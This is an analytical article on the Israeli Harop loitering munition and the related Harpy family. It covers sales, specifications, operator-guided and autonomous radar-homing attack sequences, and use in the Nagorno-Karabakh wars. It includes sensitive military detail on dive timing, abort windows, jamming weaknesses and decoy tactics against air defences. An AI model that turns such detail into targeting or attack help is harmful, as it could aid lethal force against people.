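# The IAI Harop loitering munition and its autonomous attack modes

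## What the Harop is and who has bought it

The Harop is an expendable, propeller-driven armed aircraft made by the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It takes off from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to a zone that its crew set before launch, and circles there for hours while a camera in its nose sends video to a control station. When an operator selects a target, the aircraft dives into it and its warhead explodes. IAI's October 2025 brochure *HAROP* lists the Harop's intended targets as unmanned surface vessels, command posts, supply depots, tanks and air defence systems.

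Engineers call such a weapon a loitering munition, while newspapers tend to call it a "suicide drone". Unlike an ordinary missile, it can be launched before it has a target, which helps against anything that moves or hides. The earliest loitering munitions had a narrower purpose, the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means disabling or destroying the radars and missile batteries that threaten aircraft. A radar crew can often defeat an anti-radar missile by switching the radar off for a few minutes. Keeping it off for as long as a loitering munition can stay in the air is much harder, and the radar gives no protection during that time.

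An anti-radiation seeker detects radar signals and steers the weapon to their source, so it is no use against a tank or a radar that isn't transmitting. An electro-optical/infrared (EO/IR) seeker combines a daylight camera with a thermal one and can show almost anything on the ground. The Harop's operator looks at the picture and decides what to hit.

A human is "in the loop" if no attack can happen until they approve it, "on the loop" if they can only stop an attack that the weapon would otherwise carry out, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. IAI sells the Harop as a man-in-the-loop weapon. The related Harpy NG has the same airframe but attacks radars with no operator involved. According to some trade sources, the Harop also has a radar seeker, but IAI's own descriptions do not support this.

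### From the Harpy to the Harpy NG

The first in the family was the Harpy, which IAI developed in the 1980s after the 1982 war in Lebanon. In that war, the Israeli air force had to knock out Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley before its aircraft could operate freely. IAI claims to have invented the loitering munition with the Harpy, although the South African firm Kentron had reportedly sold IAI the designs for Kentron's own loitering drone. The delta-winged Harpy weighs 135 kg, according to FlightGlobal. It has an anti-radiation seeker and no camera.

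China bought Harpys in 1994 for about $55 million, and the sale caused a serious quarrel between Israel and the United States when the weapons went back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004. The US government feared that China would use them against Taiwanese and American forces in a war over Taiwan, and it demanded that Israel seize them and cancel the contract. Israel answered that the Harpy was its own design and contained no American subsystems. In 2005 it returned the weapons to China without the upgrade. The US government suspended Israel's standing as a security partner in the Joint Strike Fighter programme, and Israel announced its readmission in November 2005.

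The Harop is a loitering munition that FlightGlobal described as a bigger and improved Harpy. The Harpy can find only targets that are transmitting, but the Harop also has a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose targets while the aircraft circles, including a radar that its crew has shut down. IAI was offering the Harop abroad by 2005 but did not show it publicly until 2009, first at the Aero India show in February, according to Airforce Technology, and then at the Paris Air Show in June. IAI (2017) described a later ship-launched version with a new launcher configuration and a modified communication channel.

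In 2016 IAI returned to radar hunting with the Harpy NG, for "New Generation". According to AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio*, written for that year's Singapore Airshow, IAI made two main changes to the original Harpy. It put the Harpy into the Harop's airframe, which let it fly higher and farther and loiter longer. It also fitted a new seeker with wider frequency coverage, especially at the low end, to deal with more modern air defence radars.

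The Harop and the Harpy NG share an airframe, so a photograph of a wing in a field is not enough to tell which of the two it came from. Airforce Technology and Air Recognition's *Approval for 54 Israeli attack drones Harop for Indian Air Force* both use "Harpy 2" for the Harop, but a reader could easily take the name to mean the newer Harpy. IAI's own numbering does not help much, since a 2021 company announcement called the Harop "second-generation" and the Harpy NG "third generation". CTech's *Kashmir’s drone war reveals the reach of Israel’s military-industrial complex* wrongly describes the Harpy as an offshoot of the Harop.

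The family also includes the Mini Harpy, a smaller electric model that combines day and night cameras with an anti-radiation seeker. It matters here mainly because several sales announcements refer only to "long range loitering munitions" and don't specify which model in the family the customer bought.

### Size, endurance, warhead and range

The Harop's dimensions are fairly well established. FlightGlobal gives a length of 2.5 m and a wingspan of 3 m, with wings that fold so that the aircraft fits in its canister. Airforce Technology gives the length as 2 m. Most of the other figures vary between sources, sometimes for identifiable reasons.

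IAI now lists the Harop's endurance as nine hours, both on its product page and in its 2025 brochure. *HAROP loiters with intent*, Donald's report from the 2009 Paris show, gave six hours, as did Defense Update's *IAI Gets $100 Million Contract for HAROP Killer Drones*. Journalists still repeat the older figure, as CTech did in May 2025. IAI does not say in its sales literature whether the weapons that India and Azerbaijan received in the 2010s can fly for nine hours.

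The warhead's weight is less certain. It is 23 kg in the early accounts, 15 or 16 kg in later references, and anywhere from 10 kg (in CTech) to 20 kg in press reports. IAI gives no warhead weight in its 2025 brochure. A lighter warhead would leave room for more fuel, which would fit the rise in endurance, but that is a guess. For estimating the damage from a particular strike, the plausible range is 15 to 23 kg.

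Sources give the Harop's range as either 200 km or 1,000 km. The first figure is the distance over which the operator can stay in contact with the aircraft through its data link. The second is how far the aircraft can fly before it runs out of fuel. It is consistent with the old endurance figure, since 1,000 km in six hours is about 170 km/h, a believable speed for a small propeller aircraft. The link is normally the tighter limit for a weapon that dives on an operator's order, but its reach is not necessarily 200 km. FlightGlobal's early description includes a satellite link, and the Naval News article *Netherlands firms up plans for multifunction support vessels* puts the reach of the version that the Dutch navy wants at several hundred kilometres.

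### India

India already owned Harpys when it began negotiating for the Harop, and in 2007 the talks concerned eight to ten systems. In June 2009 IAI announced a contract worth more than $100 million without naming the customer. Defense Update relayed hints that it was India, while Donald wrote at the time that most people believed it was Turkey. FlightGlobal later reported that the Indian air force was buying the Harop, with deliveries due the following year, and most accounts now identify India as the buyer in the $100 million contract.

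Airforce Technology records that purchase as "ten Harops" for $100 million, in September 2009. That would be $10 million for each single-use aircraft, which is implausible given that CTech puts the Harpy and Harpy NG at several hundred thousand dollars apiece. The purchase was probably for ten Harop systems. FlightGlobal describes a system as a set of transportable launchers and a mission control shelter, which can fire a number of munitions. Ten systems would match the 2007 negotiations and help explain how India had about 110 Harops by 2019.

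That last number comes from Dubey (2019), in *Govt nod for 54 killer drones from Israel for Indian Air Force*, a report for the Indian news agency ANI. Citing unnamed defence sources, Dubey wrote that the Defence Ministry had approved 54 more Harops the week before, and that the air force had renamed the weapon P-4. Zee News ran the same ANI story, so it adds no independent confirmation. Shortly before, NDTV had published a figure of 15 more, also from an ANI source, through an option clause in a contract India had signed a few years earlier. Neither report explains the jump from 15 to 54. If India bought all 54, its total would have come to about 164, but an approval is not yet a contract and does not show that India bought them.

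There are signs of other purchases. FlightGlobal's *India could buy more unmanned Harops* mentions continuing deliveries under a 2012 order, which may be a second contract or the first one under a later date. The most recent account is from CTech in May 2025, when India was using the weapon against Pakistan. CTech reported that India had been acquiring Harops since about 2010 and had enlarged the fleet "significantly" in recent years through deals worth an estimated several hundred million dollars, but it gave no quantities.

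### Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan did more than any other customer to make the Harop famous, through its fighting with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. The best public figures on its purchases come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Arms Transfers Database. *Complaint to the UN Human Rights Council Working Group* (2020), by Transparency International Anticorruption Center and six other civil-society groups, reprints an extract showing that Azerbaijan ordered 50 Harops in 2014 and received all of them in 2015 and 2016.

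SIPRI puts the order year and both quantities in brackets to mark them as estimates. Many of the quantities in the column are round numbers (50 guided rockets, 100 anti-tank missiles, 250 of another type), as one would expect when nobody outside the two governments has seen the contracts. SIPRI researchers wrote after the 2020 war that the types of weapons Israel transferred are clear, but that little is known about how many. Part of the reason is that Israel generally reports its exports of major arms to the UN register but has left out all of those to Azerbaijan.

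The price of the Harop order is not public. The database links a $1.6 billion deal with Israel to a Barak air defence system and to Heron and Searcher drones, not to the Harop. The extract covers deals only up to 2019, so it doesn't show whether Azerbaijan replaced the Harops it used in 2020.

### Other customers, confirmed and reported

The Israeli armed forces have also ordered the Harop, according to Airforce Technology. Beyond Israel, India and Azerbaijan, the evidence gets thinner.

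IAI announced two Harop sales to Asia in February 2021, the naval version to one country's navy and the ground-launched version to another customer. These contracts and a third, for a small rotor-driven munition called Rotem, were worth more than $100 million in total, and the Harop's share is unknown. An IAI representative told Dominguez and Lappin that all three customers were "new" (*IAI secures contracts for loitering munitions worth more than USD100 million*), which makes it less likely that India was one of them. The War Zone's *Ship-Launched Version Of The Israeli Harop Suicide Drone* (2021) said the naval contract was apparently the first for that version.

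Two later announcements are even less clear about which model was sold. Estonia ordered long-range loitering munitions from IAI in May 2023 for more than €100 million, according to Fiorenza's *Estonia orders long-range loitering munitions from IAI*, but IAI illustrated the news with pictures of both the Mini Harpy and the Harop. IAI also announced agreements worth $145 million with two unnamed countries, which Army Recognition's *Israel Aerospace Industries signs two contracts worth $145M for long-range loitering munitions* (2023) dates to November 2023. IAI did not specify the model there either, so neither announcement belongs in a count of Harop sales.

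Dutch plans for the Harop are much better documented. The navy wants to carry it in containers on new support ships and use it against targets on land during amphibious operations. Ground troops could use it as well. State Secretary for Defence Tuinman told parliament on 17 June 2025 that the ministry had agreed contract terms with IAI for Harops, Barak air defence missiles and jamming equipment (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2025). The ministry had an option to sign by 31 July 2025 and expected the first weapons in early 2027 and the last by the end of that year. The budget of between €250 million and €1 billion also covers the ships.

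The letter records agreed terms but was written before anything was signed. It also predates much Dutch debate about buying from Israel. On 2 July 2026, *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2026) asked the government to make no new contracts with Israeli arms companies, and noted that parliament had already adopted a motion to reduce dependence on them. The government has not gone that far. *Dutch Defence to keep buying Israeli weapons when European alternatives fall short* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the responsible minister, Derk Boswijk, told parliament in November that Israeli weapons and components would stay in the Dutch arsenal for now.

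The evidence for Morocco's purchase comes from press reports. Middle East Eye's *Morocco bought Israel's suicide drones in $22m arms deal* cites Haaretz and Defense News, which cited Moroccan sources, and adds a claim that the agreement includes production in Morocco. IAI declined to comment. *Morocco Bolsters Military with $120 Million Israeli Drone Deal* describes Moroccan negotiations to buy 200 to 300 Harpys and Harops for $120 million. That is $400,000 to $600,000 each, close to CTech's price range. At those prices, $22 million would buy a few dozen.

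Turkey is believed to have bought the Harop, but the purchase is poorly documented. Defense Update and Airforce Technology both name Turkey as the reported launch customer in 2005, and Airforce Technology puts the contract at $100 million. Later sources give the same round figure for India, and Donald's remark about the 2009 contract shows how easily the two deals were confused.

Britain and Germany both considered the Harop, but neither adopted it. In 2005 it competed under the name White Hawk in a British Ministry of Defence programme for a loitering munition. It reached the final, but the ministry chose a British-built weapon. Germany paid for work with the arms company Rheinmetall to adapt the Harop to German requirements. The Harop never entered German service, although FlightGlobal and Airforce Technology both reported a German order in 2009 and lists of operators still sometimes include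 Germany.

### American production and North Korean look-alikes

The United States, which strongly objected to China having the Harpy, may become a customer. In June 2026 IAI and the American company Palladyne AI agreed that Palladyne would make, adapt and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). According to the Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop*, Palladyne will manufacture components and subsystems in the United States and integrate the weapons, while IAI will supply engineering support and key subsystems. Singsit (2026) reported the same terms in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*. The agreement does not commit the Pentagon to buying any of the weapons. Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, has promoted them as "fairly exquisite"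 compared with the cheapest disposable drones.

In 2026 North Korea demonstrated a drone that closely resembles the Harop but did not come from IAI. It also showed an open launcher, which Nicanci (2026), in *North Korea’s Harop-Like Loitering Munition Demonstration Reveals New Clues*, read as a sign that it may be preparing for massed strikes. The drone's similar shape shows little about its seeker or about whether an operator would have to approve the dive.

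## How an attack works, with and without an operator

The Harop and the Harpy NG fly the same way until they reach the loiter area, where they circle. They differ in how the attack begins.

Most of the public detail comes from IAI or from journalists it has helped. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2023) use open sources to describe 24 loitering munitions and warn that they have not used the weapons or seen them tested. The sequences below are therefore largely IAI's account of how its weapons are supposed to work.

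### The operator-guided attack

The crew first programs a loiter area, which IAI also calls a "holding area". A rocket booster pushes the aircraft out of its canister, the wings unfold, and a piston engine takes over.

From here the autopilot flies the aircraft, and no target has been chosen yet. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with help from IAI, describes an operator in a control shelter who periodically checks the aircraft's position and status on the way.

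One operator can have several Harops in the air, selecting one to search and attack while monitoring the others as they circle. The operator directs the selected aircraft to the target area, studies its video, chooses the target and orders the dive. IAI wrote, in a web text quoted by Watts and Bode, that the operator "uses the video image to select a target, and to attack it".

Once the operator gives the order, the Harop tracks the target automatically and flies into it, at any angle from nearly flat to vertical. The warhead explodes on impact. The Aviationist gives a circular error probable of less than one metre, meaning that at least half of the hits should land within a metre of the aiming point.

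The operator can still call off the attack during the dive. The aircraft then returns to circling, and the operator can use it against the same target or another one until its fuel runs out. If the attack goes ahead, the operator can send a second Harop to film the result. IAI demonstrated the sequence to a foreign customer in 2015. IsraelDefense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (2015) reports that the weapon loitered for several hours until the target was selected and then dived directly onto it. The published account does not give the number of attempts or misses.

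Sources differ on whether the operator or the Harop searches for the target. In the older web text, the operator finds the target on video, but in its 2025 brochure IAI says the Harop locates and identifies targets and plans the attack route itself, under human supervision. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes loitering weapons in this mode as searching for predefined types of target while a human supervises and can abort. If the human could only abort, the Harop would be an on-the-loop weapon.

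According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, operators of most such weapons must authorise strikes on "system-designated targets". That would keep a human in the loop, but the operator would be approving a target that software had picked out rather than finding it. An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace for *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* that the operator decides when to attack and when to abort, while the Harop runs automatic processes of its own. The most likely reading is that software may help to find a target and always helps to track it, but that the Harop needs an operator's order to dive.

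### The radar-homing attack

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* gives the fullest account of radar homing, as used by the original Harpy. The Harpy NG follows the same sequence with a better seeker and more programming options.

People make all their decisions before launch. In a ground control centre, they plan the attack either as a separate mission or as part of one with other aircraft, and program each weapon with waypoints and a patrol area. Just before launch, they test the seeker against a radar simulator. The weapon carries a library of hostile radars, so whoever compiles that library in effect decides what it may attack.

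In the loiter area, the seeker searches for transmissions along and to the sides of the flight path. When it detects a radar, the software compares the signal with the library and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the weapon follows it into a near-vertical dive without requesting approval. The warhead explodes just above the target to maximize damage to the antenna and anything around it. The steep dive also helps the weapon survive, because most air defence systems, IAI claims, have a blind spot directly overhead.

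The crew can program several attack scenarios into the Harpy NG. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reports that if the primary target is missing, the weapon guides itself to a secondary target or crashes in a predetermined area. The original Harpy destroys itself over a designated area if it has found no radar by the end of its mission.

If the radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy NG breaks off the attack and goes back to circling. It aborts only when it loses the signal, whereas the Harop's operator can abort for any reason, such as seeing a child on the camera feed. The Harpy NG's automatic abort is meant to save the munition for later, and any protection it gives bystanders is incidental.

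Radar homing scales easily, which gives it a military advantage over operator guidance. A battery of original Harpys has three trucks with 18 weapons each and can use all 54 in a coordinated attack. A Harpy NG battery has three launchers with 12 weapons each, for a total of 36. An operator who can guide only one Harop at a time could not coordinate an attack with that many.

The Mini Harpy can attack with or without an operator's approval. Its anti-radiation seeker covers the whole hemisphere and can point the camera at whatever it detects, so the operator can look at the target before approving an attack. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, an article sponsored by IAI, says this spares the operator from searching "through a straw". IAI also offers a fully autonomous mode. Even then, according to The Aviationist, the operator can abort until the last moment, which would put a human on the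 loop. The Harpy NG's published attack sequence includes no step for an operator to abort.

### Where each mode can fail

The operator-guided mode depends on the data link. Without it the operator has no video and cannot order a dive, so a Harop that loses its link while circling should be harmless until the link returns. Losing the link during a dive is more worrying because the tracking is automatic, and the aircraft could plausibly carry on to the target with nobody able to stop it. IAI does not explain in its brochure whether the Harop continues or breaks off in that case, and how useful the abort function is depends heavily on the answer. The Harpy NG needs no link to attack, so link jamming would not protect the radar.

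IAI claims that the Harop is immune to satellite navigation jamming and presents this as an answer to "challenges in communication", but knowing the aircraft's position does not restore a jammed video link. An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace that the weapons use both internal and external navigation systems. Internal systems generally measure the aircraft's own motion, and their errors build up over time. A Harop operator might notice the drift by recognising a road or a river on the video. Nobody is watching a Harpy NG, so the same drift could shift the area it searches without anyone knowing. Palladyne AI, IAI's American partner, claims on its sales page *HARPY* that the weapon can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable. Neither company backs its claim with published test figures.

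The two modes can select the wrong target for different reasons. The Harop's operator can mistake a civilian lorry for a military one, particularly through a thermal camera, and the tracker will then follow that lorry. The Harpy NG can match a signal correctly and still attack the wrong radar, because a library entry identifies the type of transmitter but not its owner, and armies on both sides of a war sometimes own the same model. An enemy could also set up a cheap transmitter that imitates a real radar. Careful programming of the patrol area reduces these risks, but it cannot account for a radar that arrives after launch.

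People near the radar are the hardest case for the radar-homing mode because the anti-radiation seeker measures radio signals and cannot detect people. The crew has to judge before launch whether anyone will be near the radar, though the attack may come up to nine hours later and in a place the crew may not know. This is fairly easy for an air defence radar in open desert, but not for one parked beside a block of flats. If a bus stopped next to the radar during the dive, nothing in the published sequence would stop the attack. An operator might see the bus and use the Harop's real-time abort, which IAI promotes as a way to avoid collateral damage.

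### An illustration of the time available

The following figures are an illustration built from published maximums. They do not describe a real strike.

The Aviationist lists a top speed of 225 knots (417 km/h) and a maximum altitude of 15,000 feet (about 4,600 m) for the Harpy, whose current version shares the Harop's airframe. At top speed, a Harop would cover 200 km in about 29 minutes. In practice it would probably take much longer. Ynetnews puts the Harpy NG's average speed at 120 km/h, and at that speed the trip would take an hour and 40 minutes.

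The operator is under little time pressure until the dive begins. Before then, they can leave the aircraft circling, look again, and decide not to attack. At 417 km/h the aircraft covers 116 metres a second, so a vertical dive from 4,600 m takes about 40 seconds. Acceleration would shorten the dive, but only to about 21 seconds under gravity with no air resistance. A shallower dive would give the operator more time. A vertical dive from 1,000 m at the same speed would take under nine seconds.

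The operator can use only part of that time, because the aircraft needs room to pull out. IAI does not publish how sharply the Harop can turn. If it can manage about 4 g, levelling off from a vertical dive at 417 km/h would take roughly 340 m of height, which the aircraft would otherwise cover in three seconds. This fits the claim by Vayu Aerospace's IAI source that the weapon can abort "seconds before striking" its target. If someone steps out of a doorway five seconds before impact, the operator has about two seconds, minus any delay in the video and the link, to notice them, decide and send the command.

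So an operator can realistically abort if they already have doubts when the dive begins, or if they see a vehicle approaching from some way off. Being able to abort offers much less protection against a surprise late in the dive. In a Harpy NG attack, no operator is involved during the dive, and only the radar's crew can cause an abort, by switching the radar off.

### Whether the Harop has a radar-homing mode

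The claim that the Harop can also hunt radars by itself dates to its public debut. Defense Update's *Israel Unveils "Harop" Loitering Anti-Missile Drone*, published around the time of the 2009 Aero India show, describes the Harop as adding a camera to the Harpy's radar seeker. A weapon with both sensors could in principle attack in either mode.

SIPRI went further in 2017, listing the Harop as one of only four operational loitering weapons that could find, track and attack targets with complete autonomy. The others were also Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. According to SIPRI, the Harop has both a human-in-the-loop mode and a fully autonomous one. The autonomous mode seems to be reserved for suppression of enemy air defenses (SEAD), where the weapon operates much like an anti-radiation missile.

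The autonomous mode SIPRI describes therefore needs an anti-radiation seeker, so its classification holds only if the Harop has one. SIPRI cites three web pages for its claim that the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K have both modes, and they are not strong evidence. One is Defense Update's description of the original Harpy, which doesn't name the Harop and refers only to proposed follow-on systems with visual identification. SIPRI also gives the Harpy NG a human-in-the-loop mode, which IAI did not mention when it announced that weapon in 2016. SIPRI may have confused the Harpy NG with the Harop.

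Watts and Bode's catalogue contains the same conflict within its Harop entry. They classify the Harop as an anti-radiation system and quote analysts who describe it as homing on radar signals without human intervention. Yet the only sensors they list are electro-optical and infrared cameras, and they also quote IAI's description of an operator authorising the attack. They caution that public information on autonomy can be vague or contradictory.

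The evidence against the Harop having a radar seeker is more specific. An early report in Flight International mentions only an electro-optical sensor. In its 2016 announcement, IAI called the Harop a camera-guided, man-in-the-loop weapon and presented the Harpy NG as a new product because it put an anti-radiation seeker into the Harop's airframe. This suggests that the Harop did not already have one. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) likewise describes the Harop as a weapon for locating and destroying static and mobile targets, and attributes automatic attacks on transmitters only to the Harpy NG.

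Later accounts in The Aviationist, Naval News and Vayu Aerospace say explicitly that the camera replaced the radar seeker, and IAI's 2025 brochure lists only an EO/IR seeker. All of these sources depend on IAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, IAI has little apparent reason to hide a radar seeker, since it openly markets the Harpy as "fully autonomous and independent" (*HARPY*, 2025) and treats having two seekers as a selling point.

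IAI advertises the Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radio-frequency seeker (*Mini Harpy*, 2025). This may be wrong about other countries' weapons, since Watts and Bode list both for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang. But IAI is unlikely to have overlooked its own Harop, so the claim suggests that the Harop does not have both.

Early or special versions are harder to rule out. Defense Update traces the Harop's development through several international projects. One was Cutlass, a 1999 proposal with the American company Raytheon to combine the Harpy's airframe with Raytheon's sensors and a data link. The 2009 description could have come from a configuration that IAI considered and dropped. The airframe would have been large enough, since even the 50 kg Mini Harpy has room for both seekers.

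Harops may also differ in their engines, or perhaps only in the engines' labels. OSMP, an online archive of munitions photographs, shows a Harop engine with a British maker's name and notes that similar engines from the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war had different markings. These markings are not evidence of whether the seekers differ.

The standard Harop almost certainly has no radar-homing mode. It can still attack a radar, but only if an operator finds the radar with the camera and orders the dive. A version built for a particular customer might have a second seeker, but nobody has produced a contract, photograph or piece of wreckage that shows one.

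### Whether the Harop can be recovered

Some accounts also suggest that an unused Harop can fly home. SIPRI wrote that some larger loitering weapons can potentially return to base, and that the operator may "in some cases" order this after an abort, but it did not name the models. Popular Science's *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile* mentioned landing gear only as a possible feature of future versions.

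The Aviationist states much more definitely that IAI did not design the Harop or the Harpy for recovery, because landing gear or a parachute would have added cost, complexity and weight, and made the aircraft fly less well. IAI did fit simple external landing gear to prototypes so that it could study them after test flights, and this may be where the confusion started.

A Harop can go back to circling after an aborted attack, but its crew will lose it when the fuel runs out. Towards the end of a flight, the operator must either attack whatever the camera has found or waste the weapon, which gives them some reason to settle for a poorer target.

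## What is documented of its use in war

Azerbaijan has certainly used the Harop in combat, and India very probably has. The best-known Israeli case probably involved a different weapon. Most of the evidence comes from governments at war, which have reason to exaggerate what they hit and shot down. Very little of it concerns how operators chose their targets.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, April 2016

Nagorno-Karabakh lies within Azerbaijan's borders, but ethnic Armenian forces had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. Four days of fighting began there on 2 April 2016. Garibov (2016), in *Karabakh*, called it the worst since the 1994 ceasefire. On 4 April, a cameraman for RFE/RL's Armenian Service filmed a whining aircraft crossing the sky and diving behind a hill. According to RFE/RL's *Nagorno-Karabakh Witnesses Debut Of 'Kamikaze Drone'*, military observers thought it was probably a Harop,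 which would make this the first known use of the weapon in combat. The film does not show what the aircraft hit.

Armenia's Defence Ministry said that an Azerbaijani drone had struck a bus carrying volunteers to the front that day. The death toll rose over the following weeks. The first report, *At least 5 volunteers killed as Azeri drone hits Armenian bus* (2016), gave five dead, including village chiefs. EurasiaNet, as quoted in *Baku used drones not previously known to be in its arsenal* (2016), reported five or six dead and described them as soldiers. Most accounts repeat the ministry's later figure of seven, but Garibov adds that one of the wounded died in hospital on 21 April, which would make eight.

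SIPRI credits the Harop with hitting six Armenian military targets in those four days, including the bus, artillery, air defence systems and a military runway. Garibov's list is slightly different. It includes a 2S3 Akatsiya self-propelled gun and "an assembly point of soldiers", which may be the Azerbaijani description of the bus attack, but no bus. Both lists come from one Azerbaijani defence website, and Garibov notes that officials had not confirmed its account. The bus is the best supported of SIPRI's six targets because it is the only one that Armenia also reported.

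SIPRI cites the same website for its remark that Azerbaijan "reportedly" used the human-in-the-loop mode. The targets are better evidence. A bus, a runway and a howitzer don't send out radar signals, so an anti-radiation seeker could not have found them. Somebody must have picked them out on video or known where they were. A radar-homing weapon could have homed in only on the air defence units, and the standard Harop almost certainly doesn't home in on radar.

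Armenia claimed to have shot down ten Azerbaijani drones of all types during the fighting. According to Garibov, photographs or video had confirmed two of the shootdowns by late April.

### The 2020 war

Small Wars Journal's *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that Azerbaijan lost five types of Israeli-made drone, including the Harop, in border clashes in July 2020, when Armenian forces shot them down or captured them by electronic warfare (jamming or taking over a drone's radio signals). Full-scale war began on 27 September, lasted 44 days and ended in a clear Azerbaijani victory.

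Azerbaijan confirmed early in the fighting that it was using Harops. On 30 September, Hikmet Hajiyev, foreign policy adviser to Azerbaijan's president, said in an interview for Axios' *Azerbaijan using Israeli “kamikaze drones” in Nagorno-Karabakh clashes* (2020) that Harops had "proved themselves very effective" over the previous few days. He did not list any targets, and as a government adviser he was not a neutral judge of the weapon's effectiveness.

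#### How Azerbaijan attacked the air defences

The clearest short account is *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Azerbaijan reportedly fitted old Soviet An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them at the front line to draw out the Armenian air defences. A battery that fires at a decoy, or turns on its radar to track one, gives away its position. Azerbaijan could then attack it with loitering munitions, artillery or the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that drops small guided bombs and flies home. The TB2's cameras also found targets for the artillery. Each battery that Azerbaijan knocked out reduced the danger to its later drone flights.

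Armenia was badly equipped to stop this. Most of its air defences were obsolete Soviet systems (the Krug, Osa, Kub and Strela-10), and the TB2 flew too high for them. Its long-range S-300s are not designed to fight drones, and loitering munitions hit them early in the war. The Buk and Tor systems, which had a better chance against drones, arrived late and in small numbers. Russian-supplied jamming equipment disrupted Azerbaijan's drones, but only for four days.

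Uzi Rubin, who once ran Israel's missile defence programme, offered another explanation in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2020). He suggested that Azerbaijani electronic warfare may have blinded the Armenian radars, but conceded that it was not yet clear how. Decoys work best against a crew that is using its radar, and jamming makes the radar useless, but Azerbaijan could have used decoys and jamming at different times or places. The Harop's camera would have been useful either way.

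The decoys are not evidence that Azerbaijan used radar homing. Luring a radar into transmitting helps a Harop operator as much as a Harpy operator, because a battery that has just fired is much easier to find on video.

#### Which losses belong to the Harop

The S-300s are the most likely targets. President Ilham Aliyev claimed that Azerbaijan had destroyed seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and a radar. CSIS attributes the early attacks on the S-300s to loitering munitions, but acknowledges that Aliyev's numbers may be exaggerated or that some of the equipment may have survived. Azerbaijan had at least three types of Israeli loitering munition, the Harop, the Orbiter and the SkyStriker, and CSIS does not say which of them hit the S-300s.

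Azerbaijan's State Border Service, which flew some of the drones, made a much larger claim. It said that the Harop and a second drone, the Guzgun, together destroyed 290 targets (Ismayilova, 2021, *Azerbaijani border guards destroyed 290 Armenian targets by UAVs during war*). It listed ballistic missile launchers, S-300, Krug, Kub and Tor air defence systems, electronic warfare stations, tanks and command posts among them.

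The Harop cannot have accounted for most of the 290 unless Azerbaijan had far more of them than public records show. SIPRI estimates that Azerbaijan received 50 in 2015 and 2016, and it had already used some of those. Fifty single-use weapons could make at most 50 successful attacks, even with no misses and no losses to air defence. One explosion might damage several vehicles, and Israel may have sent more Harops. Axios reported that Azerbaijani cargo planes flew to an Israeli airbase in the first days of the war, and Hajiyev acknowledged that they might be carrying "military items". Even so, either the Guzgun accounted for most of the 290 or the total is inflated.

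The broader loss figures combine losses to TB2s, loitering munitions, artillery and ground troops, so they don't show how many each caused. According to Small Wars Journal, Azerbaijan claimed six days into the war that Armenia had lost 250 armoured vehicles and 39 air defence systems. CACI Analyst (2021) puts Armenia's losses for the whole war at more than 190 tanks.

Video evidence is better for the TB2 than for the Harop because the TB2 stays in the air after an attack and can film the burning vehicle. Azerbaijan showed such films online and on billboards in Baku. The Harop's own footage ends at impact, so unless a second aircraft is watching, the footage can show what it dived at but not how much damage it did. The War Zone's *The Sound Of This Nighttime Suicide Drone Strike Is Absolutely Terrifying* covers outside footage said to show a Harop hitting an Armenian outpost in the dark. An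 outpost at night is a natural target for an operator with a thermal camera, but the video cannot show whether an operator or the munition selected it.

#### Harops that failed

Armenian officials reported shooting down Harops throughout the war. On 30 September, three entered the airspace over Stepanakert, the region's main city, and the defenders shot down two, according to Armenpress' *Artsakh downs Azeri Harop loitering munitions above Stepanakert*. By 26 October the Armenian side had claimed several more. *Karabakh shoots down one more Harop drone* (2020) reports that at least two had also crashed in Iran, which borders the area, though these may have run out of fuel rather than been shot down.

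Azerbaijan unintentionally provided the best physical evidence. On 8 October Hajiyev posted photographs of what he said was an Armenian "kamikaze" drone, shot down by Azerbaijani air defences while circling a civilian area. VOA's *Whose Drone Is It Anyway?* compared the wreckage with pictures of known drones and found that it closely resembled a Harop, including a probe on the front of the fuselage and a panel in the middle. Armenia had no Harops, and VOA could not tell whether Azerbaijan had shot down its own weapon or the aircraft had crashed for some other reason.

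Both the Stepanakert report and Hajiyev's photographs put Harops over populated areas. Neither is evidence that a Harop killed a civilian there.

#### How much the Harop mattered

European Security and Defence (2021) called this the first modern war decided primarily by unmanned weapons and said that the TB2 and the Harop "dominated the fighting". Kofman (2020), an analyst of the Russian military, considered the drones' success an evolution rather than a revolution, and a confirmation of what airpower has long been able to do to a large ground force with poor air defences. CSIS also warned against exaggeration, since drones are very vulnerable to defences built to stop them and Armenia did not have enough of those. *RETEX*, a French review of the air war, rates Armenia's command and communications systems as inadequate.

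Kofman's reading fits the evidence better, at least for the Harop. Azerbaijan won with a combination of weapons against an opponent that left its vehicles bunched together in the open, and nobody has shown that the Harop caused more than a modest share of the damage. It probably contributed most against the S-300s, where a few hits could matter a great deal.

There is no strike-by-strike record of which attack mode was used. Watts and Bode caution that open sources cannot establish whether an army has used a loitering munition's autonomous functions. It is far more likely that operators guided the Harops used in 2020 than that the munitions attacked autonomously, but this inference rests mainly on the Harop's design.

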